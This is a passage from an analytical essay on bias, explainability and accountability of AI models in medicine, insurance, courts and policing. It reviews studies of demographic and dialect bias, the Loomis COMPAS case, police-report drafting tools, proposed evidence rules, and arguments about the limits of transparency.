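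The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluation for patients labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, according to Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025). For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as clinically indicated. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and often recommended basic tests or none for patients with low or middle incomes. These differences remained after correction for the number of comparisons.

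Some accounts misstate the six-to-sevenfold figure, which compares the rate of recommended assessments with clinical need. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes it as a comparison with other groups, which could give a very different number. If 5 percent of patients needed an assessment, and a model recommended one for 15 percent of patients in general and 30 percent of a labelled group, the group's rate would be six times the clinical need but only twice the general rate.

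The study shows what models recommended for written cases at one point in time, and no patient received care based on those recommendations. More care also isn't always better, since an unnecessary invasive procedure carries risks.

A later study with some of the same researchers, *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, found effects in the opposite direction. Tessler, Omar and colleagues gave 12 models 100 invented cases of dizziness. Compared with neutral versions of the cases, the models recommended mental health referral 12.2 percentage points less often for Black transgender women and 7.7 points less often for homeless patients. They recommended brain scans 4 points more often for patients with low incomes. The differences shrank when the case pointed more clearly to a diagnosis.

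In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (November 2026), Young and Matthews reported almost no bias. They asked 17 models, most of them fairly small, to rate patients' pain and decide on opioids. They varied the patients' race and sex, either stating them or implying them through a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing across the whole study. On 50 cases written by a clinician, nearly all the differences in pain ratings were statistically equivalent to zero, within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The opioid results were less precise and do not rule out differences of up to about 16 percentage points. Six differences remained significant under a weaker correction within a single model, and all six meant higher pain ratings or more opioids for Black patients.

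Young and Matthews also measured how often a model changed its answer when the prompt stayed the same. One small model reversed its opioid decision in about 17 percent of repeated pairs. Changing the patient's identity altered answers about as often as repeating the same prompt. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* (2026) found that adding demographic details to a prompt about dental X-rays changed GPT-5.4's treatment plan 9 percent of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the plan changes when the same prompt is repeated.

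The choice of model affected the recommended opioid dose far more than the patient's race or sex did. For the same set of cases, Gemma 3 12B recommended the high dose for White men in 6 percent of responses, and Llama 3.2 3B did so in 93 percent. When another supplier ran the same Gemma parameters at higher numerical precision, the model's high-dose rate rose by about 24 percentage points.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested a service that OpenAI launched in January 2026 to give the public health advice, including how urgently to see a doctor. The service gave advice that wasn't urgent enough to 17.0 percent of Black patients and 14.3 percent of White patients. That gap wasn't statistically significant, but the test was so small that the true difference could lie anywhere from about 8 percentage points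 in Black patients' favour to 14 against them.

### When the bias is in the medical notes

Models that pass a test for racial bias can still react to how a previous doctor wrote about the patient. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote neutral notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia, then replaced phrases with ones that expressed doubt, blame or contempt, without changing vital signs or test results. For example, "still has 10/10 pain" became "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10.'"

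All nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, tended to recommend less treatment after reading the altered notes. One sentence was enough to shift the decisions, and more sentences shifted them further. The effect was much larger than that of the patient's age, race or gender. More reasoning reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Having the model first rewrite the note in neutral language worked less well than reasoning.

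Some of the edits changed more than the tone. One pair contrasts a patient who "frequently overuses oxycodone" with one who "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed". A careful doctor might also respond to the difference between "frequently" and "sometimes". But such pairs are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

In a 2022 study of records from one US medical centre, Michael Sun and colleagues found that, compared with white patients, Black patients had about 2.5 times the odds of having a negative description in their notes. A model that is influenced by those descriptions could have a disparate impact by recommending less treatment for Black patients, even if it doesn't use race.

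### Do explanations help doctors catch wrong advice?

Sometimes an explanation includes evidence against the advice it accompanies. In one of Ramaswamy and colleagues' cases, a man with asthma had used his inhaler four times without relief. ChatGPT Health noted that his carbon dioxide was slightly raised, an early sign that he wasn't breathing well enough, but played this down because he could still speak in full sentences. It usually advised him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A doctor who read that explanation would probably have sent him to hospital, but the service gives its advice directly to patients.

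The service underestimated the urgency in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies. A reviewer pointed out in the *Peer Review File* (2026) that these responses covered only two conditions. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The service made no such errors in an additional test of four textbook emergencies, such as stroke.

Experiments with doctors give less reason for optimism. In a 2023 study in *JAMA*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Without help, the clinicians were right 73 percent of the time. They were also shown AI predictions, some from deliberately biased models, including one that diagnosed heart failure in anyone with a high body mass index. The biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Some came with heat maps that should have exposed the bias, because they highlighted parts of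 the X-ray unrelated to the disease. With these heat maps, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the unaided rate, and the small improvement could be due to chance.

That study predates the use of language models in clinics, and a heat map is harder to interpret than a sentence. But the pull of a wrong suggestion can be strong even without an explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing what they believed were an AI system's ratings:

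| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A real product with that error rate might lose its users' trust quickly, so the figures don't predict what happens in practice.

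Written explanations have had mixed results. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared several formats and found that doctors did better when they saw a model's step-by-step reasoning than when they saw only its diagnosis. This is the best evidence that explanations can help, although higher average accuracy doesn't mean doctors catch most errors. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) found that models' suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists. Biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit, and a chain of thought didn't restore it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review, concludes that explanations don't consistently reduce overreliance and can increase trust in wrong advice.

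AI's errors can mislead even doctors who have been trained to use it. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave advice from ChatGPT on six cases to 44 doctors who had completed such training. Those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for those who received advice without them.

Doctors also reject or overlook good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Explanations therefore need to help doctors accept good advice as well as reject bad advice, and making doctors more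 sceptical helps only with the second.

### Validation or reasons?

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam called explainability a "false hope" for individual medical decisions in a 2021 paper in *The Lancet Digital Health*. A heat map may show that a model relied on one part of a lung, but not whether it responded to fluid, the edge of the heart or a flaw in the image. A doctor tends to assume that the model relied on the feature she would have looked for. Ghassemi and her colleagues argued that hospitals should rely instead on thorough validation, including tests on patients from other places and groups. Good results would justify using a model, as they do for drugs whose mechanism is unknown.

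Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch argued in the same year that black-box models conflict with patient-centred medicine. Doctors are supposed to help patients understand their options and weigh them against their own values. Suppose a model recommends surgery on a pianist's hand over slower drug treatment because surgery relieves pain sooner. She may reasonably refuse if she cares more about keeping the full use of her fingers. But she couldn't learn from the model's accuracy figures that the recommendation depended on a priority she doesn't share.

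To consent to treatment, a patient mainly needs to know what each treatment does, its risks and the alternatives. Her doctor can explain these without knowing how the model works. The doctor remains responsible for the decision, so she needs medical reasons she would defend as her own, even if they aren't what caused the model's output. The decision is harder when the doctor can find no such reasons but the model has a better record than she does. The model's record with similar patients is then a reason to take its advice seriously, and the doctor can honestly give the patient that reason.

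That answer depends on good validation, which hospitals can do. Gondara, Simkin and Devji (2024), in *A Clinical Trial Design Approach to Auditing Language Models in Healthcare Setting*, describe how a cancer registry in British Columbia checks models that sort pathology reports. Experts classify a random sample without knowing what the models decided. The required sample size is

$$N = 2\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta}}{\delta}\right)^2 p(1-p)$$

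where p is the experts' expected accuracy, δ is the largest acceptable difference between experts and model, and the two z values reflect how much risk of a wrong conclusion the registry accepts. With p at 98 percent, δ at 2 percentage points and both z values at 1.96, N is 1,506 reports. Halving δ would quadruple the number. The registry drew its sample only from reports that an older program had already flagged as tumours, so the audit can't reveal tumours which that program missed.

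Validation by patient group is much rarer. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (2026) found only four studies of these tools in real use. The studies reported that 81 to 97.6 percent of triage decisions were safe, but none compared safety or accuracy across social or demographic groups. Ghassemi and colleagues' alternative to explanation is sound, but much of the evidence it requires doesn't exist yet for these tools.

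### What the FDA regulates

US law makes a doctor's ability to check the reasons part of the test for whether software is a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software escapes regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
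- It supports or advises a health professional rather than a patient.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software.

The FDA had treated software that gave a single recommendation, rather than a list of options, as a device. In January 2026, it said it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

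Whether a language model meets the last condition, that a doctor can review the basis for a recommendation, depends on what "basis" means. If it means the medical evidence, a model can cite the patient's test results and a guideline, and the doctor can check both. But if it means the process that produced the recommendation, no one can reliably describe it. The FDA's guidance recommends a plain-language description of the software's logic, data and validation. A developer can describe a language model's data and validation, but can't list the rules it applies to a symptom such as chest pain.

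A general model can also change categories during a conversation. The software may meet the first condition if the doctor types that the tracing is normal, but not if she uploads the tracing for analysis. Urgency matters too, since a doctor with seconds to act can't review anything independently.

Software for patients can't use this exemption, but it counts as a medical device only if its developer intends a medical use. OpenAI states that ChatGPT Health isn't for diagnosis or treatment. Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that it still serves as a triage tool for millions of people, and suggest that such services may need safety evaluation before release, as medical devices do. I find their suggestion persuasive for a service that tells people whether to go to hospital.

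### Transparency and discrimination rules

A federal rule from 2024 requires developers of certified health-record software to give users information about the predictive tools they supply. It lists 31 items, including the tool's purpose, its training data, known risks, whether it uses race as an input, and how it performed in outside tests. The rule defines predictive tools broadly enough to include language models, but its list does not include the reasons for individual recommendations.

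The requirement took effect in January 2025, but that December the responsible office proposed removing it as part of a wider deregulation. Hospitals should check whether that proposal has become final. They can also write the same items into supplier contracts, which would protect them either way.

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Since May 2025, a 2024 regulation has required hospitals and insurers covered by the ban to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their decision-support tools use inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. They must also make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from using those tools. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the regulation's extension of sex discrimination to gender identity. This matters here because some of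 the largest effects in the studies above concerned transgender patients.

The regulation works better for a traditional risk score, whose inputs a hospital can check for race, than for a language model that reads whole notes. To meet the regulation's purpose, a hospital would have to test the model's recommendations using its own patients' notes.

### Insurance denials

Health insurers use algorithms to help decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that provide Medicare benefits, allow this but require each decision to reflect the patient's own circumstances. If an algorithm predicts that a patient will leave a nursing facility after 17 days because similar patients usually do, the plan can't stop paying on day 17 for that reason alone. Before a plan issues a denial on medical grounds, a doctor or other suitable health professional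 must review it, and the notice must state specific reasons.

Patients' families have accused UnitedHealth of breaking such limits by relying on a prediction tool called nH Predict to end nursing care. The company denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of the claims but let the breach of contract claims go ahead.

Some states have set their own limits on using AI to deny care. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a licensed doctor or other qualified professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. Since September 2025, Texas has barred insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to wholly or partly make such a denial. In January 2026, the federal government began a trial in six states in which companies use AI to review requests for certain treatments under traditional Medicare. A clinician must make any denial,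 but the companies earn a share of the money they save, which gives them a reason to deny more requests.

Requiring a human reviewer achieves little if the reviewer doesn't read the file. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. A regulator could check whether reviews are meaningful by asking insurers how long reviewers spend on each denial, how often they disagree with the software, and how many denials patients overturn on appeal.

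## Courts and policing

Defendants can't choose another court the way a refused loan applicant can try another bank. Because the state can imprison them, they must be able to learn the grounds for its decision and argue against them. Judges are also supposed to give reasons for their decisions, and a higher court can overturn a decision if the reasons are bad. If a model influences the decision and the reasons don't mention it, neither the defendant nor the higher court can challenge that influence.

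### A secret score at sentencing

In the leading American case, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a much simpler tool than a language model. Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The judge received a report with risk scores from COMPAS, a program that compares an offender's criminal history and interview answers with data on other offenders. COMPAS rated Loomis high on all three of its risk scales.

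The report warned that the scores weren't intended to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The judge nevertheless cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when he ruled out probation. He imposed sentences totalling eleven years, six of them in prison.

Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, kept the weights of the factors secret. Loomis argued that he therefore couldn't check whether the court had sentenced him on accurate information. He also argued that a score based on data about groups denied him an individual sentence, and that COMPAS improperly took his sex into account.

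The court rejected all three arguments. Loomis had seen the same COMPAS report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his history, and could have corrected any mistakes. But confirming that he had 12 previous arrests would not have told him whether COMPAS gave them a sensible weight. The two sides also disagreed about whether COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor or only compared men with other men. The court accepted the use of sex either way, because it made the scores more accurate.

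Judges in Wisconsin may therefore consider a COMPAS score, but they may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also can't be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence, and any report containing the scores must warn that:

- the company has kept the method secret
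- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals
- some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk
- nobody had yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring
- the developer designed COMPAS for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

The court upheld Loomis's sentence, partly because the trial judge later said he would have imposed it without COMPAS. Nobody can test that claim, and at sentencing he had cited the risk scores as one of his reasons. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been "a significant problem". She would have required judges to discuss a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record.

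If Northpointe had published the COMPAS formula, it would have answered most of Loomis's questions. A defence lawyer could have worked out how much each arrest added to the score, and the argument about the score's use of sex would have ended quickly. Abrahamson cited research in which a model using only four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests) performed as well as COMPAS.

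Suppose instead that a language model reads the whole report on a defendant and rates his risk. His lawyer couldn't tell from the model's published parameters how much any arrest had contributed to the rating. Correcting 21 answers wouldn't protect him either, because the model processes every word, including a probation officer's adjectives and the defendant's quoted speech. In Wisconsin, a defendant who claims that the judge relied on an improper factor must prove it by clear and convincing evidence. The model's stated reasons may omit that factor, so he would need the prompt and the model version to test for its effect himself.

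### Judging people by their dialect

A defendant's way of speaking can be such a factor. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 2,019 tweets in African American English and their translations into standard American English. For example, "I be so happy when I wake up" became "I am so happy when I wake up". The researchers put each text into prompts about its speaker, without mentioning race, and compared the probabilities of different continuations. They also used unmatched tweets, because speakers of different dialects often talk about different things, and the results were similar overall.

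Researchers tested 12 versions of five models, the newest being GPT-4 from 2023. In one invented trial, they told the model only that a person was accused of a crime and had said a given text. In another, the person had committed first-degree murder, and the model had to choose between a life sentence and a death sentence.

| Outcome | African American English | Standard American English |
| --- | --- | --- |
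| Conviction | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Death sentence | 27.7% | 22.8% |

The gap between these figures shows that dialect influenced the choice, but the figures don't predict how often a model would convict real defendants. A tweet about a bad dream isn't evidence of a crime, so a competent judge would acquit everyone. The researchers also tested Appalachian English and texts with errors, and concluded that a general bias against dialects or non-standard writing couldn't adequately explain the stereotypes.

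Ordinary bias tests missed this because they involve naming a racial group and checking the answer for prejudice. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant", when the researchers asked about African Americans directly, but only negative ones, such as "lazy", for speakers of the dialect. Developers had trained these models on human feedback, which discouraged open racism, but common training sets contained no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

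A comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 shows the effect of that training. On a scale from −2 to 2, the rating of the adjectives for African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05. The rating for speakers of the dialect went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could be due to chance. Larger models showed less open prejudice than smaller ones but more prejudice against the dialect. A counterfactual test that only replaces "Black" with "White" in a file would therefore miss the prejudice against the dialect, and the auditor has to rewrite the person's speech to detect it.

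Newer models still show the bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had LLaMA-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits. The models rated the African American English versions as less intelligent, less polite and more aggressive. The gaps grew when the models saw both versions together, which is worrying for any court that might ask a model to compare two witnesses.

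Naming the dialect made the bias worse, although Hofmann and colleagues had found more favourable answers when they named the racial group. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) also found more bias when the prompt named the dialect. Kondapally and colleagues then trained models to give both versions of a tweet the same score. This reduced the bias on some traits when the models saw one tweet at a time, but not consistently in side-by-side comparisons. The researchers tested ratings of tweets, not verdicts, and none of the three models is among the strongest of 2026.

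One likely cause is the training data. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research that found African American English in only 0.007 to 0.18 percent of the documents in major datasets. It also cites evidence that reward models, which rate answers during training, often give standard English higher scores.

### Police reports from body cameras

In 2024 the body-camera company Axon introduced Draft One, which transcribes a camera's audio and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a draft police report. The officer edits the draft and signs it. Some errors are easy to catch, such as an AI-written report in Heber City, Utah, which stated that an officer had turned into a frog after the camera picked up audio from the film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background.

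A small change to a witness's words is harder to notice. In African American English, "he be at that corner" means he is often there. If the model changes this to "he is at that corner", the report places him there at that moment. The title of *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes this kind of behaviour.

The officer may also come to remember the draft instead of the event. If the report states that a suspect reached for his waistband, a defence lawyer needs to know whether the officer saw this or the model added it. To find out, she would need the original recording, the transcript, the model version and prompt, the first draft, and a log of the officer's edits. A short account that the officer recorded before reading the draft would help even more.

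The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in 2025 that Draft One didn't keep the first draft. A California law in force since January 2026 requires police to keep the first draft for as long as they keep the final report, disclose the use of AI, and record who used it and which footage it processed. These records cover most of what the defence needs, though not the officer's independent memory. They matter even in cases that never reach trial, because prosecutors use police reports to decide on charges and negotiate guilty pleas.

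### Drafting by lawyers and judges

Lawyers' use of models is the easiest to check. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The court didn't need to know how the model worked, because anyone could look up the citations. Courts can also judge a legal argument on its merits, whoever wrote it. But if a lawyer uses a model to summarise evidence, the other side needs the source documents to see what the summary left out.

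A judge's use of a language model is harder to assess because the judge also makes the decision. In 2025 two federal judges withdrew rulings that contained serious errors, and later told a senator that members of their staff had used AI in preparing them. If a model's summary omits a witness who supports the defendant, the judge could write a careful, sincere judgment without knowing that anything was missing. To reconstruct how the model influenced the judgment, a reviewer would need the documents and prompts the model received, all of its outputs and every draft of the judgment. It would also help if the judge had noted a provisional view before reading the model's output.

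In 2024, Judge Kevin Newsom of the federal appeals court in Atlanta asked three chatbots ten times each what "physically restrained" means, and published the answers with his opinion in a robbery case. Readers could see how much the answers varied and judge whether they supported his reading. Most judges would be reluctant to publish their working notes, and courts traditionally keep deliberations confidential. A sealed record of their chatbot exchanges, which only a reviewing court could open, might be a reasonable compromise.

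### Experiments with models as judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) had GPT-4o decide a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent and was not influenced by sympathy for the defendant, which is legally irrelevant. Law students had done the same, but the professional judges were influenced by sympathy.

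That result counts in the model's favour, but it covers only one case and two factors. A model unaffected by a sympathetic life story could still be affected by dialect. Applying precedent consistently also isn't enough when precedents conflict or the facts are disputed.

In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 leading models play jurors in controversial criminal cases and collected 432,000 decisions. Emotional statements by defendants could hurt their case, apparently because the simulated jurors treated them as signs of guilt or inconsistency. The political ideology assigned to a juror also strongly affected the severity of the verdict, so whoever writes the prompt can influence the verdict before the model sees any evidence.

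If a court ever used a model to decide cases, it should keep the full prompt, the exact case file, the model version and settings, and the result of every run. The parties could then rerun the case with one fact changed, which they can't do with a human judge. But these tests would show only which facts affected the verdict, so the court would still need to justify the verdict in law.

### Rule 707 and evidence from AI

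US federal courts require expert witnesses to show that their methods are reliable, including any AI they use. The rules are less clear when a non-expert presents an AI's conclusion. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces an abstract in which law professor Jeffrey Bellin notes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

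A federal advisory committee proposed Rule 707 in 2025 to close this gap. The rule, as reproduced in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, would require "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert to meet the same reliability standards as expert testimony. It would exempt basic scientific instruments.

Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Some saw no present need for a rule, while the American Civil Liberties Union and others replied that courts were already receiving such evidence. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, sets out a revised draft that covers only artificial intelligence. The draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and it would require advance notice to the other side.

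Under the draft's explanatory note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that its reliability hasn't been established. But an expert could overcome this by describing the training and showing, for example through validation studies, that the error rate is low. The studies would have to resemble the case at hand, and the court would also consider which records the system keeps and whether anyone can reproduce the output. This is a sensible standard. A court could admit results from a well-tested voice-comparison system, but would probably exclude a chatbot's opinion about who committed a burglary, because nobody has measured the chatbot's accuracy on that question.

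The draft has no legal force. The committee decided in May 2026 not to seek another round of comment on it, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the committee scheduled a symposium for October to examine whether the rule was necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. In Canada, Wilbur's *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026) reports that Ontario was drafting its own civil rules on such evidence in November.

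Even if Rule 707 took effect, it wouldn't help a defendant in Loomis's position. It would apply only in federal courts, and the ordinary rules of evidence don't govern sentencing there or in Wisconsin.

### The AI Act and guidance to judges

The EU's AI Act prohibits predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The ban doesn't cover tools that support a human assessment based on objective facts linked to criminal activity. The Act classifies several other police uses as high-risk, including evaluating the reliability of evidence and assessing the risk of reoffending when profiling isn't the only basis. COMPAS relies largely on criminal history, so an EU court would probably treat a similar tool as high-risk rather than banned.

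AI is also high-risk if it helps a judge research or interpret the facts and the law, or apply the law to a case. AI used only for administrative tasks, such as removing names from judgments, isn't. According to the Act's preamble, a human must still make the final decision. Software that only drafts police reports doesn't clearly fit any of the listed uses, although a report can affect every later stage of a case. The duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

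For now, judges mostly have guidance to follow on using AI. Interim guidance for US federal courts, issued in July 2025, permits the use of AI but warns against delegating decisions to it. It makes users responsible for checking the output and suggests that they consider disclosing their use of AI. In England and Wales, guidance updated in October 2025 advises against using AI for legal research or analysis that a judge can't independently verify. Judges there remain personally responsible for what they issue, but they generally don't have to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment, so a losing party may never learn that a model summarised the evidence.

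On 24 November, the Illinois Supreme Court (2026) announced a standing committee on AI. Its 18 members will develop safeguards and ethical standards and recommend training and oversight for the state's courts. The committee could start by requiring judges to keep a language model's inputs and outputs whenever it summarises evidence or drafts reasons, since a reviewing court can't recover them later.

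## Holding the whole system to account when the model cannot be explained

Even if nobody can find out why a model recommended refusing a loan, a court or regulator can still ask who chose the model, who wrote its instructions, who checked its output and who could have stopped it. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued for this wider view in *Seeing without knowing*, an article published online in 2016 and in print in *New Media & Society* in 2018.

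### From seeing to knowing to governing

Calls for transparency usually assume that observing a system produces insight, and that this insight adds up to knowledge that lets people govern the system. Ananny and Crawford trace this ideal to the Enlightenment and to Jeremy Bentham, who thought that people behave better the more strictly others watch them.

They think the chain fails because each step takes more than being able to see the system. An observer may see a system without understanding it, or understand it without having the power to change it. The system may also change while she is studying it. They therefore want people to look across a system as well as inside it, at the people, institutions, rules and code that together produce a result.

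If the loan officers must write a justification to override a recommendation of "Refuse" but can accept it with one click, many weak recommendations could become final refusals. Nobody would discover this effect by studying the model's parameters.

Ananny and Crawford list ten limitations of transparency. The examples here apply them to language models.

| Limitation | A case involving language models |
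| --- | --- |
| It can be disconnected from power | A public index scores developers on disclosure, yet the average score fell from 58 to 40 in a year |
| It can do harm | Publishing the bank's logs would expose applicants' debts and religion |
| It can hide things on purpose | A supplier buries the one relevant prompt change in a million pages of records |
| It can create a false choice between secrecy and full openness | A supplier refuses to publish its parameters, and ignores the option of showing them to an auditor in a secure room |
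| It can put the burden on individuals | An applicant receives a 200-page technical report and has to work out whether the model wronged her |
| It doesn't necessarily build trust | An applicant reads reasoning that mentions her religion and calls it irrelevant, and trusts the decision less |
| Professionals can use it to protect their territory | A supplier publishes attribution graphs but insists that only its own engineers can interpret them |
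| It can favour seeing over understanding | Anyone can download DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but nobody can read a reason for a refusal in its parameters |
| It has technical limits, even for a system's creators | Anthropic's researchers gained satisfying insight from attribution graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried |
| It has limits in time | A bank publishes tests of its March model, and the replacement refuses an applicant in June |

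### Understanding, technical limits and time

Ananny and Crawford draw on research about how children learn to distinguish seeing from understanding. Friedrich Froebel, who invented the kindergarten, gave children objects from which they could build complex patterns. Seymour Papert designed the programming language LOGO so that children could build models. Later designers of learning kits hid some mechanisms and let children manipulate others. The children learned by changing something and watching what happened.

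An auditor does much the same when she replaces a place of worship with a community centre and counts the approvals. If a bank has to choose between giving her a working copy of the system with the real prompt and a long description, she will usually learn more from the working copy.

The technical limits affect even the people who build a system. Ananny and Crawford mention Google's photo app, which labelled Black people as gorillas. The engineers had full access to the design but still couldn't say exactly where the error arose. Ananny and Crawford also cite Nicholas Diakopoulos, who pointed out that a program could compute a value standing for someone's race, use it and discard it, leaving nothing for a freedom of information request to recover.

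The software that runs a language model normally discards the model's activations once it has used them. Keeping them is possible but expensive. If a model has 60 layers with 8,000 activations per token in each, a 2,000-token application produces about a billion numbers, which take up 2 gigabytes, compared with about 10 kilobytes for the text itself. It is far cheaper to keep what an expert needs to rerun the application through the model and recompute the activations later. This works only if the supplier keeps its old model versions, which the bank should require in its contract.

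Disclosing all of a system's code and data would describe it only at one moment, and suppliers and banks keep changing their systems. Ananny and Crawford also ask when disclosure should happen. They point to a US environmental law that involves the public while a proposal is still being developed. A bank could likewise consult consumer groups before it decides to let a model recommend refusals. An applicant who appeals, however, needs a record of the system as it was on the day it processed her file.

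### How well the argument has aged

The article predates today's language models, and researchers have since learned more from looking inside models than it might lead us to expect. For example, Anthropic's researchers used natural language autoencoders to trace unexpected Russian answers to faulty training examples. But they worked for the developer and could search its training data. An outsider with the same tool but no access to the data could only have suspected the cause, so the case also supports looking across the system.

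Ananny and Crawford accept that holding a system accountable may require seeing its code, but they call looking inside "sometimes unnecessary and always insufficient". This fits bias testing, where black-box access is often enough, though an auditor may need the model's internal activations to notice that it has inferred someone's religion.

A supplier could also misuse this argument by asking why it should disclose anything if disclosure is never enough. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) offer a good answer in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*. They treat companies that make important decisions about people as agents of the public that may use secrecy to serve themselves. Such a company can hide bias or poor design by claiming that disclosure would reveal trade secrets or help applicants game the system. Cofone and Strandburg argue that even when nobody can interpret a model,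 companies can disclose useful facts about it, such as the characteristics of its training data, and can disclose different things to different audiences.

Under their proposal, certain patterns of error would create a rebuttable presumption in favour of further disclosure. Suppose experienced officers re-examine 1,000 of the bank's decisions and find 60 wrongful refusals and 10 wrongful approvals. Wrongful approvals cost the bank money, while wrongful refusals mostly hurt applicants, so the imbalance might show that the bank had set up the system for its own benefit. The bank could reply that one default wipes out the profit on many good loans. It would have to give its reasons, but it could publish the error counts without revealing how the model works.

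### Who will look?

Disclosure achieves little if nobody examines what a company discloses. Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability*, adapted from remarks the researcher danah boyd prepared for a 2016 European Parliament event, gives the example of Heartbleed. This security flaw entered the widely used program OpenSSL in 2011. The code was public, thousands of experts worked with it, and many businesses depended on its safety, but nobody identified the flaw until 2014.

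Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, argue that algorithms can't be held accountable without a critical audience, meaning people who are able and willing to challenge them. One of their examples is the 2050 Calculator, a British government model of energy use and emissions that anyone could inspect. Its developers noticed that very few people read the documentation, and they felt that opening the model had made people less inclined to dispute its results. They did not measure this effect, but their impression suggests that people may take openness as a sign that somebody else has already checked.

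Expert reviewers can have blind spots too. The US Congressional Budget Office, which reviewed the British pensions model Pensim2, was well qualified because it used the same type of model. Kemper and Kolkman thought this also made it unlikely to question the whole approach. Even one of Pensim2's developers had no idea how colleagues had arrived at some of its parameters. A language model that grades another model's explanations could have a similar blind spot, since both may find the same wrong explanation convincing.

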